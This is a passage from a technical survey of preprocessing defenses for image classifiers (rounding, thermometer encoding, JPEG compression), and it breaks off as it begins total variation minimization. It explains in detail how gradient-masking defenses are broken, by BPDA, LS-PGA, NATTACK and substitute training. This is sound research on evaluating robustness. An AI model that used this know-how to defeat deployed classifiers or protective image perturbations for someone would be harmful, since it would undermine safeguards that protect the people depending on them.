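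A dataset may have no clear color clusters even when many of its images do, such as a photo of a stop sign, which is mostly red and white. Feng, Feng and Prakash (2020), in *Content-Adaptive Pixel Discretization to Improve Model Robustness*, therefore gave every image its own codebook. They proved that this can help on a variant of MNIST in which each digit has two gray levels at least w apart, with different levels in different images. If the preprocessor splits the pixels at the midpoint between the lightest and the darkest one, changing each pixel by less than w/4 leaves them all on their original side. No fixed codebook gives the same guarantee, because some images will have a gray level right next to one of its boundaries.

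On real images they combined the method with adversarial training and attacked it using BPDA, with the identity in place of rounding. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under ℓ2 attack rose from 20.2% to 29.5% with adaptive codebooks, and to 38.5% when they blurred the image first. Under ℓ∞ attack the codebooks alone made little difference. The full method raised accuracy on two datasets with larger images, from 43.9% to 53.3% on satellite photographs and from 76.0% to 80.7% on a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

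These gains are larger than those fixed codebooks gave adversarially trained networks, and a gradient-free attack on 500 images did not change the overall pattern. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the defense introduces a new weakness, because the attacker's changes influence which codewords the preprocessor selects. The identity substitute does not account for this influence, so an attack that exploited it might do better.

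Some recent work still evaluates rounding with attacks that don't account for it. *Preprocessing Failure and Adversarial Detection in Depthwise-Separable Edge Vision Systems* (2026) tests 3-bit to 7-bit rounding, among other defenses, with a one-step, non-adaptive attack. In *Dithering Defense*, Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2026) use plain rounding as a baseline defense for DINOv2, a general-purpose image network. With a perturbation budget of 3/255, PGD reduced the undefended network's classification accuracy from 94.9% to 0%. Rounding to 3 levels per channel lowered accuracy on clean images by 9 points, but kept it at 80.1% under PGD and 65.7% under a stronger attack designed to survive image transformations. Neither attack modeled the rounding, so an adaptive attack might reduce accuracy much further.

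Belousov and colleagues propose dithering as a defense. It passes each pixel's rounding error on to its neighbors, which preserves the average brightness of an area. With 3 levels, dithering kept 91.7% accuracy on clean images and 87.8% under PGD. With 20 levels, clean accuracy returned to 94.9%, but accuracy under PGD was only 7.9%. The researchers also report that dithering remained robust to an adaptive attack with a straight-through gradient.

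## Thermometer encoding

Rounding still gives the network one number per pixel value, and the network can respond to that number almost as linearly as it did to the original. In *Thermometer Encoding*, Buckman, Roy and colleagues (2018) wanted to break this linearity too. Goodfellow, a co-author, had argued in a 2014 paper that it causes adversarial examples. Their preprocessor turns each pixel value into a list of zeros and ones, with more ones for brighter pixels, like the rising column of a thermometer.

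### From one number to ten

For l levels, Athalye and colleagues write the encoding of a pixel value x between 0 and 1 as a list τ(x) with the entries

τ(x)ₖ = 1 if x > k/l, and 0 otherwise, for k = 1, …, l.

With ten levels, 0.66 is above the thresholds 0.1 to 0.6 and below the others, so τ(0.66) = 1111110000. In the same way, 0.72 becomes 1111111000 and 0.15 becomes 1000000000. (Some descriptions swap the zeros and ones. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, prints 0.72 as 0000000111, which carries the same information.)

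The code preserves the order of the levels. The codes for 0.66 and 0.72 differ in one entry, and those for 0.66 and 0.15 differ in five. A one-hot code, which marks only the level a value falls into, would lose this order, since the codes for any two levels would differ in two entries.

The first layer of a network multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results. If the input is x, the pixel has one weight w and contributes w·x, a linear function of its brightness. If the input is τ(x), every entry has its own weight, and at x = 0.66 the pixel contributes w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + w₄ + w₅ + w₆. Crossing threshold k adds wₖ, and training can set each weight separately, so the contribution can rise over one range of brightness, stay flat over the next and then fall. Plain rounding doesn't allow this, because each step up adds the same amount. Buckman and colleagues report evidence that the encoding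 helped networks find more non-linear decision boundaries.

An attacker can still push pixels across thresholds. The intuition in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, that changes smaller than the spacing between levels have no effect, holds only when the change crosses no threshold. The values 0.72 and 0.75 receive the same code, but 0.69 and 0.71 receive different codes even though they are closer together. By the same calculation as for rounding, if pixel values are spread evenly, an attacker with a budget of 0.031 can push 31% of them across a threshold in the desired direction, or about 950 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image.

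### Why ordinary PGD cannot run

Each entry of the code is a step function of x with a single jump. As with rounding, its derivative is zero except at the jump, where it is undefined. At x = 0.66, the Jacobian for this pixel is a column of ten zeros. The chain rule multiplies these zeros by v₁ to v₁₀, the slopes of the base classifier's loss with respect to the ten entries. The gradient for this pixel is therefore zero, which gives PGD no direction to move in.

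An attacker who followed v₁ to v₁₀ and changed the entries of the code directly would get a code that no pixel value has, because a small gradient step would turn the first entry into something like 1.01 or 0.99. Even a list of zeros and ones can be impossible. For example, 1011110000 would describe a pixel above 0.3 but not above 0.2.

### An attack on the discrete codes

Buckman and colleagues therefore designed their own white-box attack, logit-space projected gradient ascent (LS-PGA). It searches over levels instead of pixel values, much as He and colleagues had searched among rounded images. For each pixel value, the attack works as follows:

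1. Find the levels that lie within ε of the original value and exclude all others.
2. Give each remaining level j a score uⱼ, starting from random numbers.
3. Turn the scores into probabilities, pⱼ = e^(uⱼ/T) / Σᵢ e^(uᵢ/T). The number T, called the temperature, controls how evenly the probabilities are spread.
4. Average the codes of these levels, weighted by their probabilities, and run the network on the result.
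5. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the scores, and move each score by a fixed amount in the direction of the gradient's sign.
6. Lower the temperature, which concentrates the probability on the leading level, and return to step 3. After the last round, choose the level with the highest score.

With x = 0.68 and ε = 0.031, the attacker can reach values from 0.649 to 0.711. This range contains the threshold at 0.7, so two codes are possible, 1111110000 and 1111111000. If both have probability 0.5, their average has 0.5 in the seventh entry and matches both codes everywhere else. The average depends smoothly on the scores, so the attacker can use its gradient. With x = 0.66, the attacker can only reach values from 0.629 to 0.691. No threshold lies in that range, so the attack can't change the code.

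The researchers then used LS-PGA for adversarial training. They ran seven steps of the attack on the training images and trained the network to label the resulting codes correctly.

### The claimed robustness and a transfer attack

On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.031, a network with the encoding alone kept 50% accuracy under LS-PGA. Adding adversarial training raised this to 79.16%, compared with 50.00% for the best earlier result under the strongest known white-box attack. On MNIST the improvement was much smaller, from 93.20% to 94.30%.

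These numbers depend on how well LS-PGA finds adversarial examples, and Buckman and colleagues had already collected evidence that it was missing some. They had also tried a transfer attack, using images computed on an adversarially trained network without the encoding. This attack reduced the encoded network's accuracy to 67%, while LS-PGA left it at 80%. Athalye and colleagues took this as an indication of shattered gradients. An attacker who knows the defended network can also run a transfer attack, so accuracy under the best white-box attack cannot be higher than 67%. For at least 13 of every 100 images, then, LS-PGA failed to find an adversarial example although the transfer attack had found one.

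### A differentiable substitute

Athalye and colleagues attacked the encoding with BPDA. On the backward pass they used the derivative of

τ̂(x)ₖ = min(max(x − k/l, 0), 1).

Their paper mistakenly states that rounding this function down (a floor) gives the real encoding. At x = 0.66 the ten values of τ̂ are 0.56, 0.46, 0.36, 0.26, 0.16, 0.06, 0, 0, 0 and 0. Rounding down gives ten zeros, as it does for every pixel value, because x − k/l is always below 1. Rounding up (a ceiling) turns the six positive values into ones and leaves the zeros unchanged, which gives the correct encoding, 1111110000. The mistake does not affect the attack's gradient, because the backward pass omits the rounding.

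The derivative of τ̂ₖ is 1 if x is above the threshold k/l and 0 if it is below. At x = 0.66 the substitute therefore has slope 1 for the first six entries and slope 0 for the last four, and the gradient for the pixel is

v₁ + v₂ + v₃ + v₄ + v₅ + v₆.

Suppose the first six slopes are 0.2, 0.1, −0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The sum is 0.8, so PGD makes the pixel brighter.

This gradient is a crude guide to how brightening the pixel would change the loss. A budget of 0.031 is far too small to change the first five entries, yet they make up most of the sum. Raising the pixel can only switch on the seventh entry, whose slope v₇ is not in the sum. If v₇ is 0.4, raising the pixel beyond 0.7 increases the loss, as the attacker wants. If v₇ is −0.4, the gradient is still 0.8, so the attacker takes the same step and makes the attack slightly worse. Pixels darker than 0.1 have no entries switched on, so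 their gradient is zero and the attack leaves them unchanged.

The attack still works, possibly for several reasons. Like any BPDA attack, it uses the real loss and label. Once an entry turns on, its slope is added to the sum, which can reverse a sufficiently bad step. For example, with v₇ = −1, the gradient at 0.71 is −0.2, so the pixel moves back down. An attack that can change hundreds of values can also succeed even if it moves some of them the wrong way.

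In tests by Athalye and colleagues, this was the defense where using the substitute on both passes worked many times less well than BPDA. This is unsurprising, because a network trained on lists of zeros and ones would receive τ̂ values of 0.56 or 0.06 in place of a 1. LS-PGA may have a milder version of the same problem, because until the temperature is low it evaluates the network on averages of codes, which no real image produces. It does have an advantage over the substitute, since its gradient goes to the entries that the attacker can reach.

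### Results of the BPDA attack

Without adversarial training, the encoded network's accuracy fell to 1% at a perturbation budget of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031. The LS-PGA attack had left accuracy at 50% at the larger budget. Athalye and colleagues saw no measurable improvement over a standard network without the encoding.

They then attacked a network that combined the encoding with adversarial training. They confirmed that it kept 80% accuracy under LS-PGA, as claimed, but BPDA reduced this to 30%. An adversarially trained network without the encoding kept 47% at the same perturbation budget. Carlini (2018) adds, in slides for a talk on the study, that the team reproduced the original claims against the weak attacks first used and showed the results to the researchers behind the defenses. A faulty reimplementation is therefore unlikely to explain the drop.

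### Training against a weak attack

Adversarial training tries to find network weights that keep the loss low at the worst image within the budget:

minimize over θ the average of max over δ of L(x + δ; θ),

where θ stands for the weights and δ for the attacker's change. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so training uses whatever image an attack finds. If the attack is strong, the loss at that image is close to the maximum, and lowering one tends to lower the other. If it is weak, training corrects mistakes on the images it finds and leaves more harmful images nearby untouched. The network can even improve its training loss by making the attack fail, for instance by giving it misleading gradients.

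Athalye and colleagues explain the 30% by saying that the network had learned to withstand LS-PGA, a comparatively weak attack, but not a stronger one. Their numbers fit this explanation. Adversarial training raised accuracy by 30 points under both attacks, from 50% to 80% under LS-PGA and from 0% to 30% under BPDA, so it gave some protection even against BPDA. This was less protection than a network without the encoding gets from adversarial training with ordinary PGD, which works well there because the gradients are usable.

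The comparison with 47% shows that the defense as proposed was worse than leaving the encoding out. The encoding itself may not be the cause, because the two networks were also trained against different attacks. Training an encoded network against BPDA would separate the two effects.

### Stochastic substitute training

To use BPDA, an attacker must know about the encoding and devise an approximation for it. Hashemi, Cusack and Keller (2018) tried to remove both requirements in *Stochastic Substitute Training*. Their attacker submits images and sees the network's logits, the raw class scores before conversion to probabilities, but doesn't know the network's weights or that it has a defense.

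The idea is to train a second, differentiable network that imitates the defended one around the images under attack. Hashemi and colleagues made eight copies of the CIFAR-10 test set and added random noise to them, with a larger range for each copy. They ran the defended network on all these images and recorded the logits. They then trained a small network to reproduce them, by minimizing the average of

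(Zⱼ(xᵢ + rᵢ) − Z′ⱼ(xᵢ + rᵢ))²

over images i and classes j, where Z stands for the defended network's logits, Z′ for the substitute's, and r for the noise. The noise shows the substitute how the scores change near each image, even if the label stays the same. They chose logits because small changes in the input can disappear in the probabilities through limited numerical precision.

In a preliminary test on an undefended MNIST network, the noise reduced the mean ℓ2 distortion the attack needed from 3.10 to 1.57. A white-box Carlini–Wagner attack needed 1.25, so not seeing the network's weights added only a modest amount of distortion.

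They attacked the adversarially trained thermometer network of Athalye and colleagues. They trained four substitutes, with noise ranges that grew by 2, 3, 4 and 5 brightness steps per copy, ending between 16 and 40 steps. They ran a Carlini–Wagner-style attack on the substitutes, checked after every step whether the current image fooled the real network, and looked for smaller changes whenever it did. The attack succeeded on all of the first 100 test images that the real network classified correctly, with a mean ℓ2 distortion of 2.79. Attacks using a single substitute succeeded on 96% to 99% of the images but needed larger changes, with mean distortions between 3.45 and 3.54.

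The success rate cannot be compared with the claimed 80%, because this attack had no ℓ∞ limit. If an attacker changes all 3,072 values by the full 8/255, the ℓ2 distortion is (8/255)·√3072, or about 1.74. Any image with more distortion than that exceeds the original claim's budget, and 2.79 is well above it. Spread evenly, a distortion of 2.79 would change each value by about 13 brightness steps. The test does show that an attacker who knows nothing about the encoding can still find a useful gradient.

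Hashemi and colleagues also tried an older attack that trains its substitute on the target's labels alone. It fooled the same network only 1% of the time with a limit of 8/255, and only 69% of the time even at 64/255, where people struggle to recognize the images. A defender who relied on this attack would have concluded that the network was very robust.

### A stronger attack within the budget

Li, Li and colleagues (2019), in *NATTACK*, attacked the same network at a budget of 0.031, also without using its weights. Their method searches for a probability distribution over images within the budget from which a random draw is likely to be adversarial, rather than for a single adversarial image. The average loss under such a distribution changes smoothly even where the loss itself moves in steps. For example, if an attacker draws pixel values from a normal distribution with a mean of 0.66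 and a standard deviation of 0.1, about 34% of the draws exceed 0.7 and turn on the seventh entry. If the mean is 0.67, about 38% do. The codes for 0.66 and 0.67 are identical, but the averages over the draws differ, and the attacker can use that difference to decide which way to move the mean.

In each round, the attack draws 300 images, evaluates the real defended network on all of them, and moves the mean toward those that came closest to a wrong label. Li and colleagues allowed up to 600 rounds, or 180,000 evaluations for each image attacked, and adjusted the settings for the hardest cases.

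The table lists attacks on the adversarially trained thermometer network at a budget of 0.031 or 8/255, which are almost equal.

| Attack | What the attacker uses | Success rate | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO | Differences between class scores at nearby images | 0.0% | Li and colleagues |
| Substitute trained on labels | Labels | 1% | Hashemi and colleagues |
| QL | A gradient estimated from scores at random nearby images | 42.3% | Li and colleagues |
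| BPDA | Weights and knowledge of the encoding | 76.1% | Li and colleagues |
| NATTACK | Class scores | 91.2% | Li and colleagues |

ZOO fails because it estimates slopes from very small changes to the image, which almost never cross a threshold, so it measures the same zero that the chain rule gives. QL samples more widely but still treats the result as an estimate of a gradient, and Li and colleagues attribute its weaker results to networks whose output is not smooth. They turned QL into their own attack in three steps. Keeping every sampled image within the budget before evaluating it raised the success rate to 54.7%, adding a change of variables raised it to 83.3%, and standardizing the losses in each round raised it to 90.9%.

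These success rates count only images that the network classified correctly before the attack. The thermometer network's clean accuracy was 88.5%, so NATTACK left it with about 8% accuracy, below the 30% that Athalye and colleagues had reported. Against an adversarially trained network without the encoding, the same attack succeeded on 47.9% of images. That network's accuracy fell from 87.3% to about 45%, although this test used only 1,000 images. NATTACK hardly changed the estimated robustness of ordinary adversarial training, but it removed most of the robustness that the encoded network had kept under BPDA.

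Li and colleagues also found that adversarial examples rarely transferred between this network and others, in either direction. The 67% result that first cast doubt on the defense was therefore lucky, and low transfer rates would not have been evidence that the network was robust.

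## JPEG compression

Pixel rounding and thermometer encoding handle every pixel value separately. JPEG also rounds numbers, but it first converts each block of 64 pixels into a combination of wave patterns and then rounds the strength of each pattern. As a defense, the preprocessor compresses the incoming image, decompresses it and passes the result to the classifier. Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues recommended this in *Keeping the Bad Guys Out* (2017), partly because most operating systems already include JPEG software and the method needs no knowledge of the classifier or the attack.

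### The steps of the codec

The encoder and decoder together form the codec, which works as follows:

1. The encoder converts each pixel's red, green and blue values into one brightness value, 0.299·R + 0.587·G + 0.114·B, and two color values, known as chroma.
2. It stores the chroma at a lower resolution, often as one average for every 2×2 group of pixels, because people see fine detail in color less well than in brightness.
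3. It subtracts 128 from every value, cuts each channel into blocks of 8×8 values, and applies the discrete cosine transform, F = D·b·Dᵀ. Here b is the block and D is a fixed matrix of cosines. The 64 entries of F are coefficients, and each gives the strength of one wave pattern. The first stands for the block's average, and those further from it stand for finer patterns.
4. It divides each coefficient by the matching entry of an 8×8 quantization table. The entries are generally larger for finer patterns, which matter less to human viewers.
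5. It rounds the results to whole numbers and packs them into a file without further loss.
6. The decoder multiplies the whole numbers by the table entries, reverses the cosine transform, adds 128, enlarges the chroma channels and converts the result back to red, green and blue.

A quality setting from 1 to 100 scales the table. At quality 50, the brightness table in libjpeg, a widely used implementation, has an entry of 16 for the block average and 99 for the finest pattern. At quality 75 these entries are 8 and 50, and at quality 100 every entry is 1.

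Every step except the rounding has an ordinary derivative. Chroma subsampling loses information, but it only takes averages, so each of the four pixels in a group has a slope of 1/4. (The decoder also rounds its final pixel values to whole numbers and clips them to the range from 0 to 255, which has a much smaller effect.) Let A stand for the linear operations before the rounding in step 5, and B for those after it. The chain rule gives the Jacobian of the codec as

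J = B · diag(r′) · A,

where r′ lists the derivative of the rounding for each coefficient. As with pixel rounding, these derivatives are zero except at the jumps, so J is zero too. Fardin, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *MetaCloak-JPEG*, confirmed this by measurement: at qualities 50, 75 and 90, the gradient through ordinary JPEG was exactly zero at every pixel.

### One coefficient with a step of 10

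For a coefficient c and a table entry q, the decoder recovers the value

ĉ = q · round(c/q).

Suppose q is 10, libjpeg's entry at quality 50 for a pattern with one full horizontal wave across the block. Dividing a coefficient of 37 by q gives 3.7, which rounds to 4, so the decoder recovers 40. If an attacker raises the coefficient to 40, the decoder still recovers 40, so the change has no effect. If the attacker instead lowers it to 34, the division gives 3.4, which rounds to 3, and the decoder recovers 30, so a change of 3 in the coefficient becomes a change of 10 after decoding.

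The slope at 37 is zero in both directions, so the gradient does not indicate that a small decrease has a large effect and a small increase has none. The jump also affects the whole block, because the coefficient sets the strength of a pattern that covers it. Lowering the coefficient by 10 changes individual pixels by up to 1.6 brightness levels out of 256.

### Two arguments for the defense

Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues (2018) gave two reasons in *SHIELD* why this rounding should help. Attacks do not try to preserve the frequencies of a natural image, so they tend to add fine, high-frequency patterns, which JPEG removes. The rounding is also non-differentiable, which makes the codec hard to optimize against.

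If JPEG compression erased every harmful change within the attacker's budget, the classifier would be robust to any attack method within that budget. But a codec that is hard to differentiate only makes harmful changes harder for the attacker to find.

An attacker who may change each pixel value by up to 4 brightness levels, a budget of 4/255, can use the whole budget within one block to target a single brightness coefficient. To do this, the attacker raises or lowers each pixel value by 4 levels, according to the sign of the coefficient's pattern at that point.

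| Pattern | Largest change to the coefficient | Table entry at quality 75 | Table entry at quality 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block average | 32 | 8 | 16 |
| One horizontal wave | 29.6 | 5 | 10 |
| Finest pattern | 26.3 | 50 | 99 |

In a natural photograph, the coefficient of the finest pattern is usually close to 0. The decoder recovers 0 until the coefficient reaches half the table entry. At quality 50 this threshold is 49.5, which the attacker cannot reach. At quality 75 it is 25, which the attacker can barely exceed, and only by using almost all of the change allowed in the block. The coefficient of the single horizontal wave is much easier to change, and even at quality 50 the attacker can move it by almost three quantization steps.

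JPEG compression erases many fine perturbations, but an attacker who knows about it can use coarser ones. Prakash, Moran and colleagues (2018), in *Protecting JPEG Images Against Adversarial Attacks*, noted that low-frequency perturbations survive JPEG, and that compression harsh enough to remove them also removes features the classifier needs. They proposed compressing the background harshly and the main objects lightly, since the attacks they examined had altered almost every region of the image.

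### Tests from 2016 to 2018

*A Study of the Effect of JPG Compression on Adversarial Images* (Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy, 2016) tested JPEG compression at a single quality setting, 75, against the one-step fast gradient sign method. Compression often restored much of the accuracy lost to small perturbations, but it was not enough against larger ones.

In 2017, Das and colleagues varied the JPEG quality from 100 down to 20 on CIFAR-10 and on the German traffic signs of GTSRB. They attacked the classifier with the fast gradient sign method and DeepFool, which treats the boundary between two classes as flat, moves the image to it by the shortest path, and repeats this until the label changes. They also retrained the classifier on compressed images, which they called vaccination, to produce one network for each of nine quality settings. Each network classified the image at all nine qualities,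 and the label with the most votes out of 81 was chosen.

| Dataset and attack | Original network, no JPEG | Ensemble with JPEG |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no attack | 82.88% | 83.19% |
| CIFAR-10, fast gradient sign, ε = 0.02 | 28.97% | 79.57% |
| CIFAR-10, DeepFool | 27.44% | 82.71% |
| GTSRB, no attack | 97.83% | 98.59% |
| GTSRB, fast gradient sign, ε = 0.08 | 41.00% | 73.37% |
| GTSRB, DeepFool | 68.19% | 91.70% |

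The attacks in this table targeted the original network without JPEG, so the last column measures how well these images transfer to a different system. Das and colleagues also considered an attacker who recreates the retrained networks, and they attacked each network in turn. The damage partly carried over to the others, though less so as compression increased. They did not attack the whole ensemble or compute gradients through the compression. They suggested that if an attacker learned which quality settings the ensemble used, the defender could switch to a different combination.

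The SHIELD defense of 2018 compresses each 8×8 block at a quality picked at random from 20, 40, 60 and 80. Four networks, each retrained at one of these qualities, vote on the label. Das and colleagues tested it on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The attacker had the weights of the original network, a ResNet-v2 50, but did not know that there was a defense. The table gives accuracy in percent, with a budget of 4/255 for the two sign methods.

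| Preprocessing | No attack | Carlini–Wagner ℓ2 | DeepFool | Iterative sign method | One-step sign method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.6 | 10.3 | 9.8 | 7.5 | 18.4 |
| JPEG, quality 100 | 75.0 | 74.4 | 74.4 | 52.5 | 44.0 |
| JPEG, quality 80 | 74.2 | 73.9 | 73.9 | 57.9 | 46.7 |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 72.3 | 71.9 | 71.9 | 61.5 | 50.5 |
| JPEG, quality 20 | 67.7 | 67.3 | 67.3 | 62.4 | 55.8 |
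| SHIELD | 72.1 | 71.9 | 71.9 | 65.6 | 59.3 |

According to the paper's abstract, the approach eliminates up to 98% of such attacks. This figure matches the DeepFool column, where the attack lowered the network's accuracy by 65.8 points and JPEG at quality 100 restored 64.6 of them.

That result is hard to explain by saying that JPEG removes fine patterns. At quality 100 every table entry is 1, so rounding moves each coefficient by at most 0.5 and removes very little. Chroma subsampling still removes some fine color detail, and in 2017 Das and colleagues suggested that DeepFool might mostly alter the color channels. A simpler explanation, which Xu and colleagues gave for feature squeezing, is that DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack make such small changes that a slight disturbance can undo them. The SHIELD tests used the Carlini–Wagner attack with no safety margin because larger margins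 took too much computation. Its average change to the image was about a twentieth the size of the iterative sign method's.

The results for the two sign methods fit the first argument better. Against the iterative method, accuracy rose from 52.5% to 62.4% as JPEG quality fell from 100 to 20, while accuracy on clean images dropped by 7 points. But this attack was computed without the JPEG step, so it was not optimized to avoid the patterns that JPEG erases.

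Even against such attacks, a larger budget requires much harsher compression. In *The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples*, Aydemir, Temizel and Taşkaya Temizel (2018) used an iterative attack with a budget of 15 brightness levels on 1,000 ImageNet images, which reduced an Inception v3 network's accuracy to 1.6%. They then compressed the images with JPEG to four chosen levels of distortion. The mildest compression raised accuracy only to 3.1%, while the second harshest raised it to 45.2%. The harshest raised it less, to 39.3%, presumably because it damaged the images too much.

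In their SHIELD paper, Das and colleagues described two attacks that might get around the rounding, BPDA and an earlier attack that Shin and Song designed for JPEG, but they did not test SHIELD against either. They objected that Shin and Song had reported only preliminary results on 1,000 images, and that the attack might fail against random quality settings.

### A smooth replacement for rounding

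Shin and Song (2017), in *JPEG-Resistant Adversarial Images*, replaced the rounding with a function that has a usable slope:

r̃(t) = round(t) + (t − round(t))³, with derivative r̃′(t) = 3·(t − round(t))².

For the coefficient of 37 with a step of 10, t is 3.7. The function gives 4 + (−0.3)³ = 3.973, which the decoder multiplies by 10 to get 39.73, close to the 40 that true rounding gives. The slope is 3 · 0.09 = 0.27. The earlier division by 10 and this multiplication cancel, so the recovered coefficient has the same slope. The attacker now learns that lowering the coefficient lowers the output. At 34 the slope is 0.48, and it reaches its maximum of 0.75 at the boundary between two cells.

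The replacement still jumps at t = 3.5, from 3.125 to 3.875. Its slope averages 0.25 over a whole cell, and the jump makes up the rest of the rise.

The straight-through gradient instead sets every entry of r′ to 1. Without chroma subsampling, B then exactly reverses A, and the Jacobian J becomes the identity matrix. The attacker therefore receives the base classifier's gradient unchanged, including the parts that would require fine patterns. The cubic function filters out those parts. If a fine-pattern coefficient is 5 and its table entry is 99, for example, t is about 0.05 and the slope is about 0.008, so the attack gives little weight to a change that JPEG would probably erase.

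The slope of the cubic function is zero when t is a whole number. If the same codec has just compressed the image, nearly all the coefficients are at or near whole numbers, so the attack starts with almost no gradient. Starting from a randomly perturbed image avoids this.

Shin and Song also optimized each perturbation over several quality settings at once, so that the attacker would not need to know the defender's exact setting. This is the same idea as EOT. Reich, Debnath and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable JPEG*, built a differentiable approximation of the codec that matches its output more closely than earlier ones and also has derivatives with respect to the quality setting and the quantization table.

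### Recent tests

*Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025), a study of neural-network codecs, used JPEG for comparison. The researchers placed JPEG in front of two ordinary ImageNet classifiers, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer (ViT), and measured accuracy against an attacker who ignored JPEG and against the strongest adaptive attack in their main comparison.

| Budget | ResNet-50, JPEG ignored | ResNet-50, adaptive attack | ViT, JPEG ignored | ViT, adaptive attack |
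|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 65.68% | 5.19% | 36.86% | 0.88% |
| 8/255 | 60.76% | 0.24% | 15.34% | 0.04% |
| 16/255 | 49.48% | 0.01% | 1.66% | 0.00% |

With JPEG and no attack, the ResNet-50 had 70.30% accuracy and the ViT had 74.80%. An evaluator who attacked only the undefended ResNet-50 with a budget of 4/255 would have concluded that the defended system lost less than 5 percentage points of accuracy, but it lost 65 under the adaptive attack.

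For the ResNet-50 at 4/255, accuracy also varied with the choice of substitute. The straight-through gradient left 18.70% accuracy. A continuous relaxation of JPEG based on Shin and Song's work left 8.72%, possibly because it steers the attack away from changes that JPEG erases. BPDA with a U-Net, a neural network that Räber and colleagues trained to imitate JPEG, left 5.19%. The comparison with the U-Net is not quite fair, because that attack took 100 steps and the other two took 10.

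The relaxation attack was much stronger with more steps. When Räber and colleagues ran it for 400 steps on 5,000 images, the ResNet-50's accuracy fell to 0.26% at a perturbation budget of 4/255 and 1.44% at 2/255. An undefended classifier could hardly do much worse, so JPEG adds very little robustness at these budgets.

A defender can also compress and decompress the image many times. With 50 rounds of JPEG and a budget of 8/255, PGD through all 50 rounds left 67.92% accuracy, only 2 points below the accuracy on clean images. When the attacker instead computed gradients through a single round, the accuracy of the 50-round defense fell to 7.10%, compared with 5.50% for a defense with only one round. The extra rounds therefore added almost no robustness but made the full gradient nearly useless to the attacker. This is probably because the first round leaves nearly all the coefficients close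 to multiples of their table entries, where the slope of the cubic function is almost zero, so every further round multiplies the gradient by another set of tiny numbers.

Guesmi and Shafique (2025), in *DRIFT*, also used JPEG as a baseline for their own defense. They attacked two convolutional networks and two transformers with a budget of 4/255. One attack was ordinary PGD on the undefended classifier. The adaptive attacks combined BPDA and EOT with either 40 steps of PGD or AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks. The table shows JPEG at quality 50. They do not state the quality for the adaptive tests, but the clean accuracies are identical.

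| Network | No attack | PGD, JPEG ignored | Adaptive PGD | Adaptive AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-v2 | 44.97% | 41.27% | 0% | 0% |
| Inception-v3 | 76.72% | 37.57% | 0% | 0% |
| DeiT-S | 80.95% | 19.05% | 0% | 0% |
| ViT-B/16 | 74.07% | 35.45% | 0% | 0% |

The exact numbers for JPEG are unreliable, especially those for attackers who ignored it. All the nonzero percentages in the table are whole multiples of 1/189, which suggests a test on only 189 images. With a sample that small, the true accuracy could be as high as about 1.6% where the table reports 0%. The clean accuracy of the ResNet-v2 is also oddly low, since the SHIELD tests found 72.3% for a network of the same family at the same quality setting. Under one of the ℓ2 attacks that ignored JPEG, its accuracy was 62.43%, well above its accuracy without any attack. The zeros are more believable because they agree with the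 much larger test by Räber and colleagues.

### Perturbations that protect photographs

JPEG's rounding can also act as an unintended defense for forgers, against perturbations meant to protect people's photographs. DreamBooth, a fine-tuning method, can teach an image generator to produce new pictures of a person from as few as four to eight photographs. Several research groups have proposed adding small perturbations to photographs before publication, so that a model trained on them fails to learn the person's face. But social media platforms compress uploaded images with JPEG, which weakens the perturbations before a forger downloads the photographs to train a model.

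Fardin and colleagues optimize the protective perturbation through JPEG compression, using the straight-through gradient for the rounding step. They take 200 PGD steps to increase the image generator's error, keeping the perturbation within 8/255. At each step, they average the gradients over four random transformations, most of which include JPEG. They start at JPEG quality 95 and widen the range to 50–95 over the first half of the run, because strong compression at the start made the gradients too noisy.

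The aim is to move the perturbation from fine patterns to coarser ones that survive compression. Fardin and colleagues found that at quality 50, 56.5% of the high-frequency signal remained after compression, compared with about 95% of the block averages. The JPEG layer they describe has no chroma subsampling, so with straight-through rounding its Jacobian is the identity, and it passes on gradients for fine and coarse patterns alike. Contrary to their argument, the gradient through this layer therefore cannot indicate which frequencies survive. That information reaches the optimizer only through the forward pass, where the generator receives the compressed image.

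To measure survival, they compare the perturbation δ before compression with δ′, the difference between the compressed protected image and the compressed original:

survival = √( cos(δ, δ′) · min(1, ‖δ′‖/‖δ‖) ).

The cosine measures whether the perturbation kept its direction, and the second factor measures whether it kept its size. The score, the square root of their product, rose from about 35% to 91.3%. The square root raises both numbers, but the improvement is also large in the product itself, which rose from about 0.12 to 0.83.

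It is still unknown whether the surviving perturbation protects anyone. Fardin and colleagues measured the generator's denoising error on four face images but have not yet checked whether DreamBooth fails on the protected photographs. Their method produced a higher error than PhotoGuard, an earlier protection method, at all nine quality settings, by 0.125 on average. But the standard deviations across random draws ranged from 0.05 to 0.18, and at five of the nine settings PhotoGuard's error was lower than that of unprotected images. The preprint also still contains a drafting note about filling in this table of results. Shin and Song had already made perturbations resistant to JPEG by sending gradients through a differentiable version of it in 2017, to attack classifiers, although Fardin and colleagues believe they are the first to do so.

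## Total variation minimization and image quilting

Rounding and JPEG compression simplify the image they receive. A preprocessor can also discard much of the image and rebuild it. Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, proposed two ways to do this and tested them on ImageNet alongside three simpler transformations:

- Cropping and rescaling takes 30 random crops of 90×90 pixels from a 224×224 image, enlarges each to full size and averages the network's predictions.
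- Bit-depth reduction rounds every value to 3 bits.
- JPEG compression uses quality 75.
- Total variation minimization drops a random half of the pixel values and fills the gaps with the smoothest image that roughly fits the rest.
- Image quilting replaces every small patch of the image with a similar patch from a bank of clean photographs.

Guo and colleagues argued that a strong preprocessor should be both non-differentiable and random. They expected a median filter to be a weak defense because an attacker can compute gradients through it. Randomness forces the attacker to find one change that works for the whole range of images the preprocessor might produce. They attributed the strength of total variation minimization and quilting to these two properties.

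### Fitting a smooth image to half the pixels

Total variation measures how much neighboring values differ. For a single row of pixels z₁ to zₙ, it is

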